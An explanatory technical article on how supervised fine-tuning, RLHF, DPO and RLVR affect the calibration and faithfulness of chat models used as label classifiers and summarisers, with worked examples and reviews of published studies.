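# How reinforcement learning from human feedback affects chat models used as classifiers and summarisers

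## How chat models are trained and put to work as classifiers and summarisers

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies and researchers also use them outside conversation to sort texts into categories and shorten documents, often thousands at a time, with nobody reading each result. Much of the assistant training is meant to produce answers that people prefer. A preferred answer is not always a correct label or an exact summary, and the training has side effects on both classification and summarising.

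A firm might use a commercial chat model to sort 10,000 customer messages. A script sends each message to the model with the instruction to label it "complaint" or "other", and records a confidence between 0 and 1 with the label. Labels with a confidence of 0.90 or more go straight into the firm's database, and staff read the remaining messages. The model then summarises the complaints for managers, who read only the summaries. The firm relies on the confidence scores reflecting how likely the labels are to be correct, the model not being biased towards one label, the same message getting the same label on another day, and the summaries reporting what the customers wrote.

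### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. The developer feeds the model text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so after a customer's message it may produce another customer's message.

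Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this stage, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, was fine-tuned this way on about 13,000 prompts, with answers from a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

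Next comes a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt, had them rank the answers, and did this for 33,000 prompts. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number *r*, and training fits those numbers to the rankings through

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

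where σ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the target was noisy to begin with. It was also mostly about other things: 3.5% of the customer prompts in this dataset asked for a classification and 4.2% for a summary, while nearly half asked for free writing. Whatever that reward model picked up about good labels came from few examples, or from what people liked in other kinds of text.

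Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The chat model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving the model's probabilities π away from those of the SFT model. Without the penalty, the chat model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. People don't score any answers at this stage. Researchers tried the method on summaries before applying it to general instructions.

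Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which an exponential of the reward multiplies the old probabilities, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it so that the model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. The data are pairs of a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, and training minimises

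$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with the SFT model normally serving as the reference π<sub>ref</sub>. Each step raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. "Preference training" covers both RLHF and DPO.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check of the model's answer instead of on human preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. It gave the model a fixed reward for solving a maths problem correctly or obeying an instruction that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs, and no reward otherwise. If the labels a model assigns change during this stage, human feedback is not the cause.

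Developers of commercial models now mix these stages, sometimes over several rounds, and seldom publish the mix. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024 no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by users' votes, had released that model's post-training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of about 41, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the least disclosed areas. Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists scores of 26 for Alibaba and 32 for DeepSeek, though both companies release their models' weights. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

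### From generated text to a label

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature. A sampling routine draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

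Suppose that for one message, at temperature *T* = 1, the model gives 0.60 to "complaint", 0.15 to "other", and 0.25 to all remaining tokens, such as "Sure" and "This". The firm allows only two labels, so it rescales to get a label probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80 for "complaint". Changing the temperature changes this probability but not which label is more likely. At *T* = 2 it falls to 0.67, at *T* = 0.5 it rises to 0.94, and at a setting of zero the routine always takes the top token. At *T* = 1, one in five runs that produce a label will produce "other" for the same message.

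A label may span several tokens. Its probability is then the product of the tokens' probabilities, which makes longer labels less probable, so many people use single letters instead. Chat models also tend to open with a pleasantry before giving the label. To avoid this, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, start the assistant's reply with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the next position. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such choices shift the measured confidence. A label's probability therefore depends partly on the prompt.

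If the provider returns no token probabilities, the firm can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This stated confidence differs from the label probability, and one can match the model's accuracy well even when the other does not.

### Calibration, worked by hand

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If 8,000 of the firm's messages clear the threshold with an average confidence of 0.96, a calibrated model has put about 320 wrong labels into the database. If only 88% of those labels are right, 960 are wrong, but the output looks the same.

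The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* predictions into bins *B<sub>m</sub>* by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here are ten invented predictions in two bins.

| Bin | Confidence in the chosen label | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
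|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 5 of 6 | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.117 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.117 = 0.12. Confidence is too low in the first bin and too high in the second. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, the two errors nearly cancel, and a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.80 give an ECE of 0.02. The ECE therefore depends on how the predictions are binned, and also on which probabilities are counted. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins and count the probability of every answer option, whereas the table counts only that of the chosen label. It would be a mistake to compare ECEs across papers without checking both choices.

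The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the two wrong answers in the table are the one with confidence 0.60 and one of those with 0.95, the score is 0.17, and the error at 0.95 accounts for more than half of it.

ECE and the Brier score can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier assigns a confidence of 0.80 to all ten of its labels and gets eight right. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.16. A second also gets eight right, but assigns 0.99 to those eight and 0.55 to its two errors. Its ECE is worse, at 0.12, but its Brier score is better, at 0.06. The firm should prefer the second classifier, because a threshold of 0.90 would accept the eight correct labels and send only the two errors to staff, whereas staff would have to check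 all ten labels from the first.

A classifier can score well on both accuracy and calibration and still be of little use. Suppose 7% of messages are complaints and a classifier labels every message "other" with probability 0.93. It is 93% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it finds none of the complaints. It is also perfectly consistent, meaning that its label stays the same when someone repeats the request or rewords it without changing its meaning. A well-calibrated model can also be inconsistent. If a model gives two labels probabilities of 80% and 20% for each of a set of ambiguous messages, and samples its labels at temperature 1, those probabilities may be well calibrated, but a second run will change many of the labels. At temperature zero, a model can make the same mistake on every run, such as labelling a sarcastic message as praise.

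Summaries must also be judged on faithfulness, the degree to which a summary reports the content of its source, whether or not that content is correct. If a customer writes that a parcel took 40 days and the shipping log shows 14, a faithful summary gives the figure as 40. A summary that gave 14 would be true but unfaithful. Ouyang and colleagues measured something close to this by counting how often answers contained information absent from the input, on tasks such as summarisation where that should not happen. The rate was 41% for GPT-3, the base model, and 21% for InstructGPT, so post-training can evidently help as well as harm.

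### What a comparison between models can show

That last result compares a base model with a chat model. Such a comparison measures the combined effect of all post-training and usually of the prompt format too, because a chat model normally receives its input inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the template by testing six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in three conditions: the base model, the chat model without its template, and the chat model with it. ECE rose by about 16 percentage points from the first condition to the last, and the template accounted for nearly 3 of them. The design can't show how much of the remaining 13 or so came from SFT, preference training or RLVR.

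Base models are also less free of assistant-style data than they used to be. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a late phase of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing such a base model with its post-trained version may understate the effect of assistant-style training. Many other models have no public base version to compare with. Alibaba released none for Qwen 3 32B, and commercial providers rarely release theirs.

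OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the notable exception in reporting results, though not in providing access. It includes calibration plots from before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the chat model's matched it much less closely. The two scored about the same on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI did not disclose its training method or how it constructed the data, so the drop in calibration can be attributed only to post-training as a whole, which included RLHF. Such reporting is still rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

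The best evidence on the effect of preference training comes from comparing checkpoints, the saved versions of one model after each training stage. Lambert and colleagues report scores for all three post-training stages of their 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge picks the better of two answers, the win rate was 12.4% after SFT, 33.5% after DPO and 34.5% after RLVR. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the scores after the same stages were 29.3, 29.3 and 29.1. In this recipe, DPO raised the win rate by 21.1 points and did not change the recall score. Researchers can now repeat such comparisons on several models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for the Olmo 3 family at 7 and 32 billion.

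Checkpoints also help researchers avoid attributing an effect to the wrong training stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tracked how the conversational and reasoning variants of Olmo 3 choose between risky options. The pattern across stages was consistent with the hypothesis that the first round of SFT was the main source of the difference between the variants. A researcher with only the finished models might well have attributed that difference to preference training.

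A DPO checkpoint shows only what DPO adds after one particular round of SFT, with one particular set of preferences, many of which were synthetic in Tülu 3. The final stage may not be pure RLVR, since for the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 it included prompts whose answers no program can verify. The biggest problem for claims about RLHF is that these public series use DPO instead. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two methods share an objective, which is a good reason to expect similar effects but doesn't guarantee them, because the methods learn from different answers during training.

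Comparing successive versions of a commercial model provides the weakest evidence about what caused a change in behaviour, because the provider may have changed the pretraining, the post-training or the software around the model. Sometimes only the software differs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and where Fable 5's safety classifiers intervene, its scores resemble those of an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also addressed some weaknesses in conversations about self-harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that claude.ai places before a conversation, and left the training fix for later models. Users who saw the answers change had no way to tell whether the prompt or the model had changed.

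The firm with the 10,000 messages may not mind that the commercial model's training recipe is secret. It can run the same messages through two snapshots, which are dated versions requested by name, and count exactly how many labels an upgrade would change. To learn why they change, it has to reason from open-weight models. That inference is safer when an effect appears in several model families and at the same training stage in each, but it remains an inference because the firm can't check it against the commercial recipe.

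## Why preference training makes a model's probabilities more extreme

The RLHF objective has an exact optimum, so we can calculate how the training would change a set of label probabilities. The favoured label usually becomes more probable, but not always.

### The optimum of RLHF

For a prompt *x*, let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model, normally the SFT model, gives to an answer *y*. With *r* again the reward and β the weight of the penalty, RLHF looks for new probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*) that maximise

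$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) over answers drawn from *p*. Both terms are therefore averages over the same answers, and they combine into one:

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all answers, *Z*(*x*), gives a distribution *p*\*:

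$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{p_0(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The objective is now −β KL(*p*‖*p*\*) + β log *Z*(*x*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at *p* = *p*\*. Each answer's optimal probability is its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

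Rafailov and colleagues go through these steps in an appendix because DPO depends on them, but the result is older. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley derived it for language models and interpreted it as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the proof to Peters and Schaal (2007), among others. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to research that treats control problems as inference problems.

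*Z*(*x*) cancels when comparing two answers *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{p^*(a|x)}{p^*(b|x)} = \frac{p_0(a|x)}{p_0(b|x)}\times\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1, by 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They concede that someone who wants a summary may only care about the best one, but add that measuring the model's uncertainty requires the full distribution.

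### Sharpening and reversal

Suppose the firm now sorts its messages under three labels. For one type of message, the starting model gives 0.6 to "complaint", 0.3 to "question" and 0.1 to "praise". Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, so 60% of such messages are complaints.

In the simplest case the reward follows the starting model's own preferences. Let the reward be 0.75 log *p*<sub>0</sub> and β be 0.5. Then exp(*r*/β) equals *p*<sub>0</sub> to the power 1.5, and the optimum is proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub> to the power 2.5:

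$$0.6^{2.5} : 0.3^{2.5} : 0.1^{2.5} = 0.279 : 0.049 : 0.003$$

After rescaling, the labels have probabilities of about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. "Complaint" is still the top label and right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is now 24 percentage points too high. A small difference in reward is enough to cause this. The reward for "complaint" is only 0.52 points higher than for "question", which corresponds to 63% of people preferring "complaint".

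Raising the temperature can reverse this sharpening. Setting the temperature to *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales, so a temperature of 2.5 restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly. The value 2.5 comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which reports that this single temperature largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations.

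Rewards may be higher for answers that already have high probability under the base model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that annotators tend to favour these answers, even over others that are equally correct. A reward model that learned annotators' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

Suppose instead that the reward model gives "question" one point more than the other two labels, with β still at 0.5. The probability of "question" is multiplied by 7.39 before rescaling, and the three labels' probabilities become about 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. The model is now 76% confident in a label that is right 30% of the time. Adjusting the temperature can't fix this, because it raises the probabilities to a positive power, which never changes their order. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive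 reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix, and a change in the order of the labels would be one such distortion.

A reward model could make such a mistake by learning to reward an irrelevant feature. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a part that reflects how acceptable an answer is and a spurious part that happened to correlate with people's preferences in the training data. Confident wording could belong to the spurious part. The exponential applies to both parts, so a smaller β amplifies both.

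The effect of β on the reversal is easiest to see in numbers:

| β | "complaint" | "question" | "praise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

At β = 2 and β = 1, the top probability is lower than it was before training. So preference training can flatten a model's probabilities if the reward disagrees with the starting model and has only a weak effect. It makes them more extreme when the reward agrees with the starting model, or disagrees strongly enough to outweigh the starting probabilities.

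All of this describes the target of training, which a real run may not reach because it stops early or because the model can't represent *p*\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the second problem for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. With such rewards, the ideal result would be the starting model with its invalid answers removed and the rest in their old proportions. The paper argues that if the model can't represent that distribution and β is small, training drifts towards a model that produces a narrower and narrower range of the valid answers. The argument is qualitative and illustrated with a toy model, but it suggests that real models could end up even more concentrated than the formula implies.

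### How cross-entropy differs

Pretraining and SFT instead minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the same set of messages, 60% are complaints, 30% questions and 10% praise. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.90, compared with 1.14 for the sharpened model and 1.37 for the reversed one. Any probabilities other than the true frequencies give a higher average loss. Gans calls a loss with this property by its standard name, a strictly proper scoring rule.

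Maximising average reward favours extreme probabilities, even when the reward is for being correct. Suppose a message has a 0.6 chance of being a complaint, and two other labels have chances of 0.3 and 0.1. A correct label earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. A model that samples labels with those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 points per message, while one that always answers "complaint" earns 0.60. Only the KL penalty limits the push towards extreme probabilities. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called the switch to a reward-maximising objective a plausible partial cause of the less varied text that models produce after RLHF.

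Like RLHF, DPO gives no direct incentive for a label's probability to match how often the label is right. Its loss is also minus the logarithm of a probability, but this is the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. Minimising the loss fits the model to people's choices between answers, and it has the same optimum *p*\* as RLHF.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A loss that is lowest at the true frequencies doesn't guarantee calibration, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an argument for why base models are still close to calibrated. They measure confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. When the answers are one-token labels, each label is its own group.

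Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering the favoured answer's probability to 60% whenever it is 70% would reduce the average loss on those questions by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no rule that adjusts the favoured answer's probability according to the model's confidence in it can lower the loss. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models.

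To explain why pretraining would reduce the loss in these ways, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. The nearest theorem, by Błasiok and colleagues (2024), concerns idealised training that finds the network with the lowest loss in a given family, which real training is not guaranteed to do.

The argument also depends on the adjustment being easy to learn, which is not obvious for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, the model must adjust the probability of the first token, before it has written an answer whose confidence it could check. The paper proves that if the model can already compute its confidence at each point in the answer, a small extra circuit is enough to produce the adjusted token probabilities. A network can therefore represent the adjustment,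 but training may not find it. The difficulty mostly disappears for a one-token label, because the confidence is the label's probability at that position.

The complete claim, that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, is therefore a conjecture, though one link in the argument is fully proved. The experiments support it. Across more than 650 evaluations of base and chat models, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were not, which fits the argument, since a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data, so a firm with its own unusual definition of "complaint" can't assume that even a base model will be calibrated.

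The argument for calibration fails at its first step under a reward objective, because lowering an overconfident 70% to 60% reduces cross-entropy but needn't raise the reward. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but their theory doesn't rule it out. Any pressure towards overconfidence has to come from the reward, as in the sharpening example, because losing the pressure towards calibration doesn't create one.

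SFT still uses cross-entropy, so it should do less harm. In line with this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found no built-in tendency for SFT to make outputs too uniform. Depending on the model and dataset, the outputs could also be too varied.

### Preference collapse

Overconfidence might seem to be the fault of bad reward models. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a perfect one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer *a* and 30% prefer answer *b*, and the reward model captures this exactly. The human odds are then 7 to 3, and the formula for two answers becomes

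$$\text{trained odds} = \text{starting odds}\times(\text{human odds})^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the starting model is indifferent, the trained model also prefers *a* by 70 to 30. If the starting model leans towards *a* by 79 to 21, the trained model prefers it by 90 to 10. If the starting model is indifferent but β is 0.1, the trained model assigns *a* a probability of more than 99.9%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, because the minority's preference almost disappears.

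The same thing happens in both of the earlier examples. In one, the rewards correspond to 63% of people preferring "complaint" to "question", and the trained model gives "complaint" a probability of 85% between those two labels. In the other, the rewards correspond to 73% preferring "question", and the trained model gives it 79%.

The trained share doesn't have to exceed the human share. If the starting model gives *a* only 20%, then at β = 1 the trained model gives it 37%, although 70% of people prefer it. For the trained share to be higher than the human share, the starting model must lean the same way as people do, or β must be small enough for people's preference to outweigh the model's opposite lean. Xiao and colleagues also note that real reward models are imperfect, and that β can then help by correcting the scale of their scores.

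Preference collapse doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. If 70% of people prefer the correct label and a model gives it a probability of 99%, the model no longer reflects the minority's preference, but its prediction is more accurate. Calibration worsens when the model becomes just as certain on messages where the label most people prefer is wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested their account by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, mainly with β = 1. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt, the starting model very often gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They then replaced the usual KL penalty with one that encourages varied answers. The divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. This is good evidence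 that the usual penalty contributes to the mismatch, though much of it remained.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that the starting models favoured some answers so strongly because the answers differed in length, and longer answers usually get far lower probabilities. This cause of collapse doesn't apply to one-token labels, which all have the same length.

### From long answers to single labels

The formula for *p*\* describes complete answers to the kinds of prompt used in training, and most of those answers are much longer than a label. Classification requests were rare in the InstructGPT data. If training included few or no preferences between labels, any change in the model's label probabilities is a side effect of training on other kinds of text.

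The size of that side effect depends on how the model generalises, which the formula doesn't describe. With β = 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000. If the answers are 200 tokens long and the change is spread evenly, each token's odds change by only about 5%. If each answer is a single-token label, that token's odds change by the full factor of 22,000. Training on long answers could therefore leave label probabilities almost unchanged or distort them badly.

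Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, assert that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model becomes too sure of A, B, C or D. They tracked the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model through pretraining, SFT and DPO and found it significantly overconfident after DPO. They also found poor calibration in two other DPO models and in Vicuna-7B, which they class as an RLHF model. These results show that overconfidence on single letters can accompany preference training, but not that collapse on long answers causes it, because no experiment varied the collapse and measured the effect on the model's confidence in the letters.

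Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated when it answered questions in a full sentence, and the other two models were better calibrated. This suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration. But they measured confidence by grouping sampled sentences by meaning, so the result isn't direct evidence about the probability of a label token.

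The temperature result from Kadavath and colleagues is closer to the firm's situation because it concerns questions with a fixed set of options. If one temperature largely repairs the model's probabilities on three different evaluations, training must have sharpened those probabilities more than it reversed their order. They mention a similar finding on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. This pattern doesn't identify the cause, because annotators preferring likely answers would produce it, but so would anything else in training that scaled up all the logits together.

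Public checkpoints allow a more direct test. For each message, a researcher can plot the log odds between two labels after preference training against the log odds before it. Sharpening by a power of 2.5 would give a line through the origin with a slope of 2.5. A reward for one particular label, as in the reversal example, would leave the slope at 1 and shift the line by 2. Researchers could then repeat the training with short and long preferred answers to measure how much of either effect carries over from long text to labels.

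## How well label probabilities match accuracy, and what recalibration recovers

The first measurements date from 2022 and 2023 and cover models now several generations old. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large base models, unlike the RLHF model, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Many later papers, including the 2025 work by Xiao and colleagues on restoring calibration, treat that rise as evidence about RLHF, although the rise reflects post-training as a whole.

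### Six open-weight models

The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is more recent and more detailed. They used MMLU questions and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On average, the chat models run without their template were 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The smallest and largest changes were in these two models:

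| Model | Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| | Chat, no template | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| | Chat, template | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| | Chat, no template | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| | Chat, template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated, and in each family the larger model's calibration worsened less. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average total rise in ECE is 11.8 points instead of 15.8. The template's effect varies widely, accounting for about half of the total rise in both Llama models but only 0.2 of the 20 points in Qwen3 4B.

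The paper describes its scores as covering all four answer options, but Gemma's scores fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone, a discrepancy that affects how far the scores can be relied on. A model that is right 58% of the time and always certain would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.42 on its chosen answers. Over all four options, no model with that accuracy could have a Brier score above about 0.32.

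The test also seems to have used only 285 questions, five from each of the 57 subjects, since 15 of the paper's 18 accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285. With that few questions, the template's 1.1-point gain in accuracy is about three questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few points by chance. The effect of post-training is much too large to be sampling error. The effect of the template is less certain, though it goes in the same direction in all six models.

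### Which training stage is responsible

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tracked two models' average confidence on MMLU through post-training. The first was Zephyr, which was built from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. Its confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The second came from the AlpacaFarm research project, which trained Llama 7B with SFT and then PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. Its confidence rose at both stages. Most public checkpoints come from DPO, so the AlpacaFarm result is especially useful for showing that RLHF itself made a model more confident.

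The Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the DPO version was again the badly calibrated one, used the same Zephyr lineage. Two different measures of confidence, label probabilities and agreement between sampled answers, therefore point to DPO as the stage that damages calibration, but both come from one training recipe. The Llama 3.1 model that Xiao and colleagues followed is better evidence that the pattern is more general, because it also became significantly overconfident after DPO.

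But overconfidence doesn't require preference training. Xiao and colleagues describe Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but their appendix mentions only supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Vicuna's expected calibration error was still 0.142. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also attribute much of the overconfidence to instruction tuning and synthetic data.

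This seems to conflict with the theory that cross-entropy encourages calibration, but the likely explanation is overfitting. Cross-entropy favours calibrated probabilities on new data only while the loss on that data is close to its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers stop pretraining a language model before that loss starts to rise, whereas people training image classifiers often keep going to improve accuracy and end up with overconfident models. SFT that repeats a small dataset several times may also cause overconfidence. This would explain why SFT raised Llama's confidence but did not change Mistral's, though none of these studies varied the amount of SFT to check.

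He and colleagues did run one experiment in which they controlled what the model learned. They trained Llama 7B on a trivial task, picking which of four options matched a given word, and separated two things that post-training usually changes together. One is the format, meaning whether the model starts its reply with "(A)" or with something like "It's (A)". The other is the choice between A, B, C and D. In symbols, for an answer *y* in format *F*,

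$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,F)\,p(F|x)$$

Training the model only on the answer format left it about as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model was with worked examples in its prompt. Training it on which answer to choose, even in a trivial task unrelated to MMLU's exam questions, made it overconfident on MMLU with both SFT and DPO, and calibration was worst with DPO. The experiment used only short answers, so it doesn't show that preferences between long answers have the same effect.

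The evidence suggests that preference training is a common cause of overconfidence but not the only one. DPO raised confidence in the two lineages where researchers isolated its effect, and PPO did so in one. The effect of SFT depended on the recipe. For a commercial model with an unpublished recipe, there is no basis for saying how much each stage contributed to its overconfidence.

### Labels that follow written reasoning

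Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and much of that ability comes from RLVR. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR with SFT by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. The tasks included labelling messages "Safe" or "Unsafe" and answering commonsense questions. The SFT models learned to give the label immediately, while the RLVR models reasoned first and received one point for a correct label.

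On the moderation data, the 8-billion-parameter model began with an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.173. SFT brought these to 88.1% and 0.039, and RLVR to 88.8% and 0.107. The RLVR model was wrong on 11.2% of the messages, so an ECE of 0.107 means it was nearly certain of almost every label, including the wrong ones. The difference persisted on XSTest, a held-out set of prompts for catching over-cautious models, where the SFT model had an ECE of 0.068 and the RLVR model 0.135.

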